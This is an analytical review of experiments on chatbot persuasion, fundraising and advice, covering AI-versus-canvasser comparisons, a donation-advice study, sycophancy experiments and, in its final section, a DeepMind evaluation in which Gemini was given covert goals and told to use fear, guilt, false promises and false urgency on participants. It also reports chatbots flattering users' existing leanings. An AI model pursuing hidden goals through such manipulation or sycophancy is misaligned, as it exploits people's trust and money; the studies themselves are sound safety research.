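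Participants also named €1.89 more on average for each additional point of empathy for the cause, and €1 more for each additional point of closeness they felt to the chatbot. But they filled in the questionnaire after naming an amount, so a person who had just said €8 may have reported more empathy to match. If nobody paid, neither answer cost participants any money, so the agreement between the two can't show that either would predict a real gift.

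### The political-action experiments

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned conversations and measured opinions and actions in the same people, with some real stakes. Their two experiments on political action collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so roughly 3,200 responses came from people taking part a second time.

Each participant talked about one of eight causes, which the researchers matched to real British petitions and the organisations behind them. Six causes appeared in both experiments: electoral reform, the treatment of mother pigs, facial recognition, the right of asylum seekers to work, the protection of trees, and child poverty. The September 2025 experiment added nuclear war and bank lending that contributes to climate change. The March 2026 experiment replaced these with care for disabled children and economic inequality. Participants rated their support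 for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales before and after the conversation.

In 2025 the researchers used five models and three kinds of persuasive conversation. They instructed some models to give information about the petition's subject and others about the organisation, and gave the rest an instruction drawn at random from a pool of 200. About a fifth of the 8,000 participants had a control conversation instead.

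The persuasive conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points and raised the average donation by 4.9% of the bonus. These figures do not show that the conversations affected donating less than signing, because the first is a change in the share of people who signed and the second is a change in the average share of the bonus donated. If every additional donor gave half of her bonus, a 4.9-point rise would mean that nearly 10% of people had become donors, which is not far below the increase in signing.

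The models were told to seek signatures rather than money, so the donation result shows their effect carrying over to a different and costlier act. People may have come to care more about the cause or the organisation, or they may have felt awkward about refusing a few pence to an organisation whose petition they had signed.

Participants in 2025 also had the clicking task, which took effort, and the chance to redirect money to GiveWell, which cost them nothing. In 2026 the researchers replaced the bonus donation with 25p that participants could send to the petition's organisation, to GiveWell or to neither. Only the 2025 experiment therefore provides evidence that a conversation about politics can lead people to give up part of their own bonus.

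The 2026 experiment mainly compared eight ways of getting people to act, using 9,950 participants and four models. Two strategies provided information, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action can achieve. A third tried to arouse sympathy and anger. In the next four, the model helped participants plan exactly when and how to act, described them as people who act on their values, led them from small commitments to larger ones, or asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. In the eighth, the model could combine any of these strategies or use none of them.

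Every strategy increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points and by 19.7 on average, and the combined version had the largest effect. Faisal reports that about 21% of people signed after a control conversation and about 40% after a persuasive one. With about 2,000 people in the control group, chance could shift the average effect by only about two points either way. Even the weakest strategy had a larger effect than the average conversation in 2025, but the researchers had also changed some of the models and causes, so the strategies may not explain all of the difference.

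The strategies differed much more in their effects on opinions. The increase in support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and for some strategies the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average.)

### Whether opinions and actions move separately

The researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also led the most people to act. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in 2025, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in 2026. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

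These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not people. For example, four chatbots might raise signing by 18, 20, 19 and 21 points, and support by 10, 10, 2 and 2 points. Every chatbot would have increased both, and within each group the strongest supporters may be the most likely to sign. But a campaign that picked its chatbot by the effect on support would, on average, gain no more signatures than one that picked at random.

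The correlations are also very imprecise, because their sample size is the number of versions, not the thousands of participants. The standard formula gives the following 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Versions compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

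The combined interval rules out a near-perfect match between the two effects. It is consistent with a correlation of 0.5, which would make an opinion survey moderately useful for choosing between chatbots, but also with a moderately negative correlation, which would make the survey misleading. There is therefore no evidence of a correlation, but 23 data points are far too few to show that none exists.

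Random error also pulls the measured correlations towards zero. In 2026 each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so its signing rate had a random error of about 1.5 percentage points. If all eight strategies were equally effective, chance alone would typically put the best and worst about 4 points apart. The actual gap was 7.5 points, so a good part of the ranking may be noise. The problem was worse in 2025, when each of the 15 versions had only about 430 participants.

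The AI versions may have been too alike for a correlation to show up. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared persuaders that differed more, and found that AI had the larger effect on both opinions and donations. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more, according to Faisal, than a group of experts that included canvassers and champion debaters. It also raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, adding 21p per person against their 7p. This is only one comparison, and the opinion and fundraising experiments had different participants and topics, but it suggests that opinion surveys can detect a large difference between persuaders even if they are poor at ranking similar versions of a chatbot.

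All of these correlations concern petition signing, so they don't show whether ratings predict donations, which people may decide on differently because donating costs them money. The 2025 data could answer this, since everyone in that experiment had a bonus to give from, but only roughly. If gifts vary from person to person by 35% to 40% of the bonus, which can easily happen if many people give nothing and some give everything, each version's average would have a random error of nearly two points. The donation effect was only 4.9 points, so it would be hard to tell which of the 15 versions had really raised more money.

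The researchers' advice to measure behaviour directly doesn't depend on the true correlation being zero. If the correlation could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.5, a study that measured only opinions can't reliably show which chatbot would get people to act.

### Changed minds or mobilised supporters

Decisions involving real money could be a stricter measure of the same change that ratings pick up. On this view, a persuasive chat makes people care more about a cause, some of them say so on a rating scale, and those who mean it give money. Alternatively, the chat could prompt people to act on a view they already held. A participant may have thought for years that child poverty is a disgrace but never been asked at a convenient moment to do something about it. She could sign or give without changing her opinion.

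The political-action experiments give several reasons to take mobilisation seriously. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in action came mostly from people who did. The researchers concluded that this was not only because supporters were already near the top of the rating scale. Information also seemed to matter for opinions but not for signing. Opinions shifted more after the versions of the conversation from which people said they had learned more, but the researchers saw no such pattern for signing. That null result is based on the same small number of versions as the correlations, so it should be treated with the same caution.

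The split between supporters and everyone else is weaker evidence for mobilisation than it looks, because opinion change alone could produce it. Suppose people sign only if their support is at least 6.5 on a finely graded version of the seven-point scale. A sceptic who moves from 3 to 4.5 still won't sign, while a supporter who moves only from 6.3 to 6.6 now will. The opinion effect would appear among sceptics and the signing effect among supporters, even though the chat had moved everyone along the same scale.

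The sizes of the effects are harder to explain this way. Suppose that support follows a bell curve and that the top 21% sign after a control conversation. Raising everyone's support by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, the range the strategies achieved, would lift signing to between just under 22% and about 29%. But even the strategy with the smallest effect on signing raised it to about 37%, which would require a shift in support of almost half a standard deviation. This model is simplified, and noise in people's ratings makes shifts in support look smaller than they are, but no reasonable correction for noise would turn 0.02 into 0.5. At least one strategy therefore got many people to sign while hardly changing what they said about the petition.

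For petitions, mobilisation explains much more of the effect than attitude change does. The request itself may account for a large part of the effect, since the control group could also sign but no chatbot had spent several minutes encouraging them to.

It is less clear that mobilisation explains the donations. The conversations in the 2025 experiment weren't aimed at raising money, so a direct request explains the extra donations less easily than the extra signatures. People may have given because the conversation improved their view of the organisation, or because they already approved of it and the conversation reminded them of it. The average increase of 4.9 points is compatible with either explanation.

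The difference between mobilising supporters and converting sceptics doesn't matter if the concern is that AI systems could get people to part with their money, since a supporter who gives 50p loses as much as a converted sceptic who does the same. It does matter if a researcher treats donations as a more honest kind of opinion poll, because they may conclude that a chatbot changed people's minds when it only got existing supporters to donate.

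Researchers can check this by measuring support before the conversation and reporting donations separately for people who start out supportive, neutral and hostile. In the Save the Children experiment, they could use the ratings participants gave before their conversations to see whether the 21-point increase came mainly from people who already wanted to give.

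## Models that ask for donations and models that give advice

A study can ask participants to divide money between themselves and a charity after talking either to a chatbot that argues for donating or to one that helps them decide how much to give. If the chatbot argued for donating, a larger gift means that the persuasion worked. If it gave advice, it had no target, so a smaller gift is as much an effect of the advice as a larger one, and a participant who keeps to her original plan may still have had good advice.

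In a 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to raise money for Save the Children, and people gave 21p more of a £1 bonus. In another experiment that year, Maier and colleagues let people consult a model about how to divide £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The average gift was slightly lower than with no advice, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiments differed in many other ways, and the second was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, so the results don't establish that asking for donations works and giving advice doesn't.

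### Claude against professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the human fundraisers, who were 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for four prizes of between £250 and £1,000. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently performed best in the team's experiments on political opinions.

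Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked with Claude, 1,019 talked with a canvasser and 341 had a control conversation. In the first three rows below, one point equals one penny per participant.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average donation, Claude against control | +21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Average donation, canvassers against control | +6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |
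| Average donation, Claude against canvassers | +14.7 pp | 11.3 to 18.1 |
| Share who gave, Claude against canvassers | +6.0 pp | 2.6 to 9.5 |
| Average gift among givers, Claude against canvassers | +12.9 pp | 10.0 to 15.8 |

Claude's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been as small as 1.5p. Ratios from about 2 to 11 fit the data reasonably well. The 14.7p gap is more reliable, since it hardly depends on the small control group.

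Most of that gap came from larger gifts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of people gave after talking with a canvasser, and that those who gave averaged 60p. Adding the published differences gives 86% and 72.9p for Claude. Averaged over everyone, including people who gave nothing, that is 48p for the canvassers and 62.7p for Claude. The extra givers account for only about 4p of this 14.7p gap. The real share of people who gave after talking with a canvasser must be roughly two-thirds or more, because otherwise the three differences between Claude and the canvassers would be inconsistent with each other.

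Participants also rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven ways of encouraging a gift, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on every one. On a 100-point scale, Claude led by 10.3 points for its assigned strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but by 15 points for helping people plan when and how to give. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about the conversation highly. If so, the ratings can't show which strategy raised the money.

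The typed chat probably suited Claude better than the canvassers, who do much of their work by talking. The canvassers had a week to prepare but no practice conversations, and they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. In the opinion experiments, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as champion debaters, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers did not try this with donations, so it is unknown whether Claude would still have raised 21p with shorter, slower messages.

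The sums were also tiny by the canvassers' usual standards. Their firm's campaign for Save the Children had raised about £36 per donor, but nobody in this experiment could give more than £1. A ten-minute conversation brought in an extra 7p and cost about £23 in wages, at £140 an hour.

### Four and a half months later

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the original conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back. They gave those who returned a new £1 bonus and again let them donate to Save the Children. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers. People who had talked with Claude gave 1.4p more than people who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more.

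A lasting advantage over the canvassers of more than about 5p, a third of the original gap, is therefore unlikely. A small lasting effect compared with no appeal is harder to rule out. The margin of error on that comparison was nearly 5p either way in the original experiment, and it was probably wider in the follow-up because the small control group had presumably shrunk. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, so about 14% of it lasted. If the same share of the donation effect had lasted, it would be 3p, which is too small for this follow-up to detect.

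The follow-up did not include a new conversation, so it tested whether the first one had made people more generous towards Save the Children in general. Someone who gave 80p in the spring may have felt in September that she had already done her share. The fading of the effect matters less to a fundraiser than to a political campaigner, because the charity keeps the money from the spring. The effect would matter more if a chatbot could return to the same people and raise another 21p each time, but nobody has tested this.

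### Advice about dividing £97

Maier and colleagues ran their advice experiment on Carrier, a new platform for studying live chats with an AI or another person. They recruited 600 people through Prolific and kept 572, including those who acted as advisors. Of the 423 who made a donation decision, 144 consulted ChatGPT-5.5, 150 consulted another participant and 129 decided without advice.

The model and the human advisors received similar instructions, which explained the decision but included no guidance on whether a large gift was better than a small one. Participants with an advisor entered a provisional amount, discussed it in a live chat for four to five minutes on average, and then made their final decision. Participants without an advisor went straight to the final decision. A gift would cost a participant money only if that participant won the lottery, so the expected sacrifice was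 much smaller than the amount chosen.

People gave an average of £25.80 after consulting the model, £28.30 after consulting a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Participants nevertheless thought far more highly of the model than of the human advisors. On seven-point scales, they rated its trustworthiness at 5.64 against 4.35 and its rationality at 5.82 against 4.45, gaps of nearly one standard deviation. The model wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisors about 65. It was also more likely to share facts about the charity, name a split it favoured and explain its reasons.

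These ratings are consistent with the donations, because an advisor can be honest, explain what a mosquito net costs and still leave a participant content to give the £30 she had planned. Ratings of how much the advice had changed people's minds were much closer, averaging 2.92 for the model and 2.43 for the human advisors. People also rated the AI above the humans in the fundraising experiment, where they did give more. A high opinion of the model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will change what people do with their money.

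Another weakness of the comparison between model and human is that only 64% of participants who talked with a person believed they were doing so, even though the researchers had truthfully told them. Everyone who talked with the model believed what they were told. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at the pairs who believed they were both human, though those groups were smaller.

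### How large an effect the advice experiment could have missed

The paper's title states that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The margin of error is £3.90 either way for the average with the model's advice and about £4.15 for the average with no advice. The margin for the difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(3.90² + 4.15²), or about £5.70. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these intervals.

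| Comparison | Difference in average gift | 95% confidence interval | As a share of the £97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's advice against no advice | −£4.60 | −£10.30 to +£1.10 | −11% to +1% |
| Human advice against no advice | −£2.10 | −£7.80 to +£3.60 | −8% to +4% |
| Model's advice against human advice | −£2.50 | −£8.00 to +£3.00 | −8% to +3% |

In the first row, any increase in the average gift due to the model's advice was probably no more than about £1. But the advice could also have cut the average gift by £10, a third of what people gave without it, so this result would do little to reassure a company concerned that its chatbot was making users stingier.

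The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the model's advice and no advice only if the true difference was at least about £8. In the political-action experiments, conversations raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus. An effect of that size would be £4.75 here, and the experiment would have detected it only a little more than a third of the time.

Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. In the comparison between the model's advice and no advice, the data were 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which they rightly treat as weak evidence. The two comparisons with human advice gave ratios between 5 and 6.

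Even these higher ratios depend on the effect sizes the researchers assumed were likely. They used a standard assumption that an effect, if it exists, has an even chance of being larger than 0.71 standard deviations. Individual gifts in this experiment had a standard deviation of about £24, so that threshold is about £17. The data are evidence against effects that large, but they are much less informative about whether the advice changed the average gift by £3 or £4.

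The comparison between the model and the human advisors is more precise than it appears in the table, because participants in both groups had entered a provisional amount. Those amounts had a correlation of about 0.83 with the final gifts, so adjusting for them shrinks the margin of error from £5.50 to roughly £3. The difference still wasn't significant, so the two kinds of advice probably led to average gifts within about £5 of each other.

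The same adjustment is impossible for the group without advice, because the researchers never asked its members for a provisional amount. The groups therefore differed in more than the advice, since people in the advised groups may have felt tied to the amount they first entered.

### Why one model raised giving and the other did not

The small sample alone can't explain the different results. An effect of 21% of the prize would be about £20, roughly seven times the standard error (the typical random error in the estimate), so Maier and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it.

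The most obvious explanation is that the models had different goals. Claude was instructed to win a donation, while ChatGPT was instructed to help with a decision. An investment experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, supports this explanation. People chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 percentage points. People were choosing investments for themselves, so the experiment did not measure sacrifice, but it shows that a chatbot's effect on choices can reverse depending on what it promotes.

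Having a goal can't fully explain Claude's results either, because the canvassers had the same goal, along with prize money and years of practice, and raised less than a third as much. Claude may have needed both an instruction to raise money and the ability to produce persuasive text quickly. It also had more time than the advisory model, since the typical fundraising conversation lasted ten minutes, more than twice as long as the average advisory chat.

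Flattery is another possible explanation. If a model tells generous people that their generosity is admirable and cautious people that their caution is sensible, it gives neither group a reason to change. Maier and colleagues used another model to classify the transcripts, and it labelled 87% of the AI advisors as affirming what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisors. Outright challenges were rare, at 0% and 3% respectively. However, "affirming" was a broad category that included building advice on the person's plan, so telling someone who planned to give £30 how many nets that would buy could count.

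Flattery was probably not the main reason for the null result, because the less flattering human advisors had no detectable effect either. Participants also reported that the human advisors had changed their minds slightly less than the AI had. Flattery might still have lowered gifts by giving excuses to people who wanted to keep the money, as the researchers suggested at the start of their paper. The £4.60 drop is consistent with this, but it could easily be chance.

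*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives more direct evidence, because the researchers randomly varied how flattering the model was. The 1,510 participants each faced ten economic decisions drawn from a set of 30, and for each one they first said which way they were leaning. They made some of the decisions without a chatbot, and in the rest they talked with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

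The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Those who leaned towards a higher choice ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower than without a chat, and those who leaned towards a lower choice ended up 0.10 higher. With the more flattering version, both shifts were too small to detect.

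These shifts nearly cancel out, so comparing only the average choice with and without the chatbot would have shown almost no effect, even though the conversations moved people on both sides. The same could have happened with the £97. At least five participants changed their gift by more than £50 between their provisional and final decisions, four downwards and one upwards. Without provisional amounts from the group that had no advice, we can't tell how much of this movement the advice caused.

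The pattern is less clear for decisions about other people. Eight of the 30 tasks involved a moral choice, such as sending money to a stranger or contributing to a shared fund. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.07 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. Two of the eight tasks were also hypothetical.

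In one of the printed conversations, an agreeable chatbot may have changed a participant's decision. She had $3 and was leaning towards putting little into a fund that three people would share. The chatbot called this reasonable and calculated that each dollar she contributed would return only 40 cents to her. But it also suggested a middle option of contributing 40% to 50% of her money, and she put in $1.61. This is only one case, and she might have contributed as much without the chatbot.

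Maier and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the model and the human advisors had similar effects because they recommended similar amounts. The model named an amount in 64% of its conversations, with an average of £36.70, and the human advisors did so in 33% of theirs, with an average of £35.90. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, whether they asked it as a participant or as an advisor. In conversation, it apparently adapted to the person it was talking to.

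The match may have a simpler explanation. Both the model and the human advisors had read instructions that included an example in which someone called Alice keeps £50 and donates £47. This example could easily make a near-even split seem normal.

The advisors recommended similar amounts, which helps to explain why it made little difference who gave the advice, but not why advice failed to raise giving at all. The recommended amounts averaged about £6 more than people gave with no advice, so donations should have gone up if participants had followed them. Either people discounted the suggestions or the advisors tended to name high amounts to people who already planned to give a lot.

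The difference in goals seems the most plausible of these explanations, but no experiment has isolated it. The two studies also used different models, charities, sums and methods of payment. One compared the model with a chat about something else and the other with no chat, which affects how much pressure participants feel to donate. To test the goal alone, researchers would have to keep the model, charity and bonus the same, and randomly assign the model either to raise money or to help the person decide.

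### Other paid experiments on advice

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut*, report that advice does make people more generous. In their study of three games played for money, advice raised giving in a dictator game by 8% and contributions to a shared fund by 19%. Human and AI advice both made people more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect.

This result conflicts less with the £97 experiment than it seems to. If the 8% is a relative increase, the same effect would add about £2.40 to an average gift of £30.40. The interval for human advice in the £97 experiment includes an increase of that size, and the interval for the model's advice only just excludes it.

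The advice was also different. Babin and Chauhan's (2024) appendix to an earlier version of *Chatbot or Humanaut* reprints the texts, which participants read but couldn't reply to. The AI's advice for the dictator game was that an even split might feel satisfying to participants who valued fairness, and that giving nothing would earn them the most. The endowment was 100 tokens, worth $1, and the researchers paid out only one of the three games, chosen at random.

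The appendix also shows a problem with comparing advice from people with advice from chatbots. Some groups chose which source to read, and one of these groups could pay for the advice. People who prefer human advice may already be more generous, so a difference in giving between those who chose human advice and those who chose AI advice might not be caused by the advice. Another group received advice from a randomly chosen source, and researchers can attribute a difference in giving to the source only in that group.

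For selfish choices, the content of advice seems to matter more than who gives it. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a person. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could punish someone who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. They punished more harshly if the advice had been to behave generously, and more leniently if it had been to behave selfishly. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although participants held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice.

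A planned trial could help show whether AI advice changes giving when people can choose to ignore it. Jiang and Ye (2026) registered the trial as *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games* and plan to run it between September and December 2026. Participants will play dictator, trust and public goods games first without AI, then with an assistant they can consult. Comparing each person's decisions in the two rounds removes much of the variation that made the £97 experiment imprecise. But because everyone plays without AI first, a change in the second round could also come from practice or second thoughts. A group that played twice without AI would show how much people change their decisions anyway.

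## Giving up a bonus in tests of AI manipulation

The fundraising and advisory models had no instructions to mislead anyone. Google DeepMind has used similar choices about a bonus to study whether a model with a hidden goal could manipulate people into acting on it. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, its researchers ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering three subjects in each of three countries. They recruited 10,101 people, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

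The researchers treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. It gets around people's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger, whereas an honest argument leaves them free to weigh the evidence. Someone might donate after either, so a donation can't show that manipulation took place. The researchers therefore took separate measurements of how often the model used manipulative tactics and of what people believed and did afterwards.

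### One-sided chats and one-sided cards

Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In the policy experiments, Americans might rate from 0 to 100 how much they supported work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups.

One group talked with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second group talked with a model that also had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told this model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five turns on each side. A third group read static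 information cards instead of talking with a model.

The cards were as one-sided as the chats. In the policy experiments, participants read six arguments, either all for the policy or all against it. In the other experiments, participants read three points in favour of one option and three against the alternative. A result of "no difference" therefore means that the chat worked no better than the cards, though it may still have had an effect.

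This makes the comparison stricter than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the control conversation was unrelated. Here everyone had just read or heard a case for one side, so much of the effect of hearing any appeal would cancel out.

After rating the subject again, participants faced two choices. In one, which required no money, they could say they would sign a petition, or ask to talk to a financial or health adviser. The other involved their bonus.

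### What each money choice cost

In the policy experiments, participants could give some or all of a guaranteed bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180, in steps of 10%, to a civic group the researchers had invented. Participants expected the money to come out of their bonus, so this choice passes the cost test.

The published counts record only whether people gave, so they can show whether a conversation created more donors but not how much money it raised. A 30p gift counts the same as a gift of the whole £3. If 15% of British participants gave something, the average donation could be anywhere from 4.5p to 45p per participant.

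In the health experiments, participants chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One was stronger but had more side effects or less certain ones. Participants could then exchange part of their bonus for online credit towards a trial. Giving up 20% of the bonus bought three days' supply, and each further 20% bought one more day.

Buying the trial was a forfeiture in the strict sense, but an increase in purchases could simply mean that more people thought the product was worth the price.

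In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a risky one. After fixing their plan, they learned they had an extra £1 or $1, which they could keep or stake on the plan. The researchers told them that a replay of historical market data would determine the result. A return above 5% would double the stake, a return between −5% and 5% would leave it unchanged, and a loss of more than 5% would halve it.

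The fund descriptions suggest that the bet's average return was even higher than the £1.17 calculated earlier for three equally likely outcomes. British and American participants read that the steady fund might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. The table applies the payout rules to those figures, assuming that the replay covers one year and that both funds do well or badly together.

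| Plan | Return in a good year | Return in a bad year | What a £1 stake becomes | Average if both years are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the steady fund | +8% | −2% | £2 or £1 | £1.50 |
| Half in each fund | +16.5% | −13.5% | £2 or 50p | £1.25 |
| All in the risky fund | +25% | −25% | £2 or 50p | £1.25 |

On these figures, someone with everything in the steady fund could not lose. The same is true of any plan with at least 87% in that fund, because the loss in a bad year would be no more than 5%. For other plans, if the chance of a good year is *p*, the stake is worth 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) pounds on average, which is more than £1 when *p* is above one-third.

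Staking the bonus was therefore a good bet for nearly anyone who didn't mind some risk, so it fails the cost test. Participants had reason to notice this, since they saw a table of payouts and took a quiz on them.

The offer differed slightly in India, where the steady fund might lose around 5% in a bad year, at the edge of the range that left the stake unchanged. The instructions also warned of losing "part or all" of the stake, although the payout table showed a loss of half. The paper gives the Indian stake as ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in the instructions.

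### The results by subject

The raw counts below combine the three countries. The paper's table omits the number of people who declined to sign the petition after talking with the model told to use cues, but the donation counts show that this group had 1,193 people in total.

| Choice | Information cards | Model with a covert goal only | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 409 of 1,218 (33.6%) | 462 of 1,192 (38.8%) | 481 of 1,193 (40.3%) |
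| Policy: gave some of the bonus | 147 of 1,218 (12.1%) | 174 of 1,192 (14.6%) | 175 of 1,193 (14.7%) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 173 of 1,020 (17.0%) | 220 of 1,145 (19.2%) | 225 of 1,144 (19.7%) |
| Finance: staked some of the extra bonus | 531 of 1,020 (52.1%) | 686 of 1,145 (59.9%) | 713 of 1,144 (62.3%) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 214 of 1,051 (20.4%) | 228 of 1,079 (21.1%) | 227 of 1,059 (21.4%) |
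| Health: exchanged some of the bonus for a trial | 102 of 1,051 (9.7%) | 107 of 1,079 (9.9%) | 117 of 1,059 (11.0%) |

The next table gives the corresponding odds ratios against the card group.

| Choice | Covert goal only: odds ratio (95% interval) | Told to use cues: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: petition | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Policy: donation | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
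| Finance: adviser | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Finance: investment | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health: adviser | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Health: trial | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

In public policy, both models made significantly more people willing to sign the petition than the cards did, but the differences in donations were not significant. For the model with only a covert goal, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both choices, and the donation estimate is less precise because far fewer people donated. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the chats could persuade people to sign a petition for free but not to give money.

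Each model raised the share of donors by about 2.5 percentage points, with intervals from just below zero to just above 5. In the two chat groups combined, 349 of 2,385 people donated (14.6%), which is 2.6 points more than in the card group (interval 0.2 to 4.9). The researchers did not plan this comparison, and it is not adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. It is therefore only weak evidence that the chats affected donations, but it is certainly not evidence that they had no effect.

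The finance results are clearer. Compared with the cards, the share of people who staked money was 7.9 percentage points higher with the covert-goal model and 10.3 points higher with the model told to use cues. Requests for an adviser rose only slightly, and those increases could be due to chance.

In finance, the card group had about 125 fewer people than either chat group. If each participant had an equal chance of joining each group, sizes this uneven would arise only about 1% of the time. The researchers may have aimed for unequal groups, or more people may have dropped out of the card group. Even if 125 people had dropped out and all of them would have invested, counting them would bring the card group's share to 57%, which is still below both chat groups, though by much less.

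In health, neither model detectably changed either choice. The model told to use cues could have raised the share buying a trial by up to 3.9 percentage points or lowered it by up to 1.3. The health data therefore don't rule out an effect as large as the one on policy donations.

The researchers conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards. With the cards, only 17% of people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved substantially further towards it in finance, compared with 58% in health. With the model told to use cues, the figures were 49% in finance and 59% in health. The model therefore had a large advantage in finance mostly because the cards had so little effect there.

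The health cards may have worked well because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also rated the model's knowledge lower in health, at about 3 out of 5 compared with more than 4 in finance and policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

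### Changed opinions counted as payments

The researchers always offered participants a chance to donate to a civic group that agreed with their final opinion. But they defined the behavioural measure as willingness to donate to an organisation that matched the goal of the model or cards. By that definition, a donation counted as a success for the model only if the participant ended up on the model's side.

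Suppose a model argues for the Medicaid work requirement. A participant who remains opposed sees an appeal from the "National Health Access Coalition", which campaigns against the requirement. If she gives 90 cents, she makes a real sacrifice, but it doesn't count as a success for the model. If she changes her mind, she instead sees an appeal from the "Foundation for Opportunity and Independence", and the same 90-cent gift counts as a success. The model has changed which group she gives to, but it hasn't made her willing to give more.

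The counts are consistent with this reading because donors and non-donors add up to all 3,603 people in the policy experiments. The researchers kept those who ended up on the other side, so under their definition these people count as non-donors even if they gave money.

The opinion data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, if we assume that everyone who started out neutral or in agreement ended up on the side that the cards or model argued for. In the card group, 174 of the 553 people who initially opposed the cards' position switched sides, compared with 232 of 508 in the covert-goal model group.

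| | Information cards | Model with a covert goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Ended on the promoted side | 69% | 77% |
| Gave money, as a share of those people | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| Gave money, as a share of the whole group | 12.1% | 14.6% |

If the model had changed only opinions, 17.5% of the people on its side would still have donated, and donors would have made up about 13.4% of the whole group. By this calculation, the change in opinions accounts for more than half of the 2.5-point increase in donors and about three-quarters of the increase in willingness to sign the petition.

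These are illustrations rather than estimates, because some people surely moved away from the promoted side, and new converts may be less willing to pay than people who had held the view for years. But the illustrations show that the donation measure could rise substantially even if nobody became more willing to give up money.

In finance and health, the definitions create the opposite problem. The researchers counted people who staked money on "the investment strategy" or bought "the chosen supplement", but did not say these had to match what the model had promoted. If the model argued for the risky fund and a participant put everything in the steady one, staking her pound on that plan would still count as a success. The finance result is therefore better evidence that people became more confident in their plans than that they followed the model's advice.

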